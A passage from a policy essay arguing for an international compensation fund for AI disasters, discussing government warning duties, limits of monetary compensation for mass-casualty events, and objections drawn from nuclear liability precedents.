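Governments would also have a duty to receive warnings and pass them on. OpenAI's email went unseen for about 36 hours, and the portal stayed online for another four days. Each member state should name an office that can receive a warning at any hour. If a government learns of a danger to another state and does not warn it, the fund could withhold payment on that government's own claims while still paying its citizens, much as the oil funds do when a state fails to file its oil reports. This penalty would have little effect on a government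 that expects to make no claims.

### Losses that money can't repair

If an AI disaster killed a million people, a $20 billion fund could pay $20,000 for each death. If the disaster also caused the banks to fail, the fund might have no way to pay anyone. An accident that killed everybody would leave no one to make a claim. Kierans and colleagues point out, in discussing the US nuclear scheme, that a ceiling on liability doesn't limit the damage an accident can do.

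Some people may also object that a fund puts a price on risks that nobody should be allowed to take. A developer that had paid its levy could argue that society had accepted the danger, even though the people in danger never agreed to it. Tran describes a similar dispute over the Paris Convention, in which Germany and Austria objected to placing all liability on the operator. One concern was that this put efficiency ahead of justice by letting other negligent parties escape responsibility.

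A supporter of a fund can reply that developers already take these risks, and that having no fund wouldn't forbid this but would leave victims to bear the losses. The treaty could also state that paying the levy gives a developer no licence and no defence in court, and that regulators can still stop its work.

This is a good answer for damage that money can repair, but the objection has some force because the Price-Anderson Act helped nuclear power, a dangerous industry, to start. AI developers have already gone ahead with little insurance, which suggests that a fund would encourage them less. It could still help the industry grow faster by reassuring cautious customers and investors.

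Compensation is inadequate for disasters that could kill millions, because no payment afterwards could make up for them. Governments would have to decide separately whether a company may build or release a system that could cause such a disaster, and the company's record of paying the fund's levy should not affect that decision.
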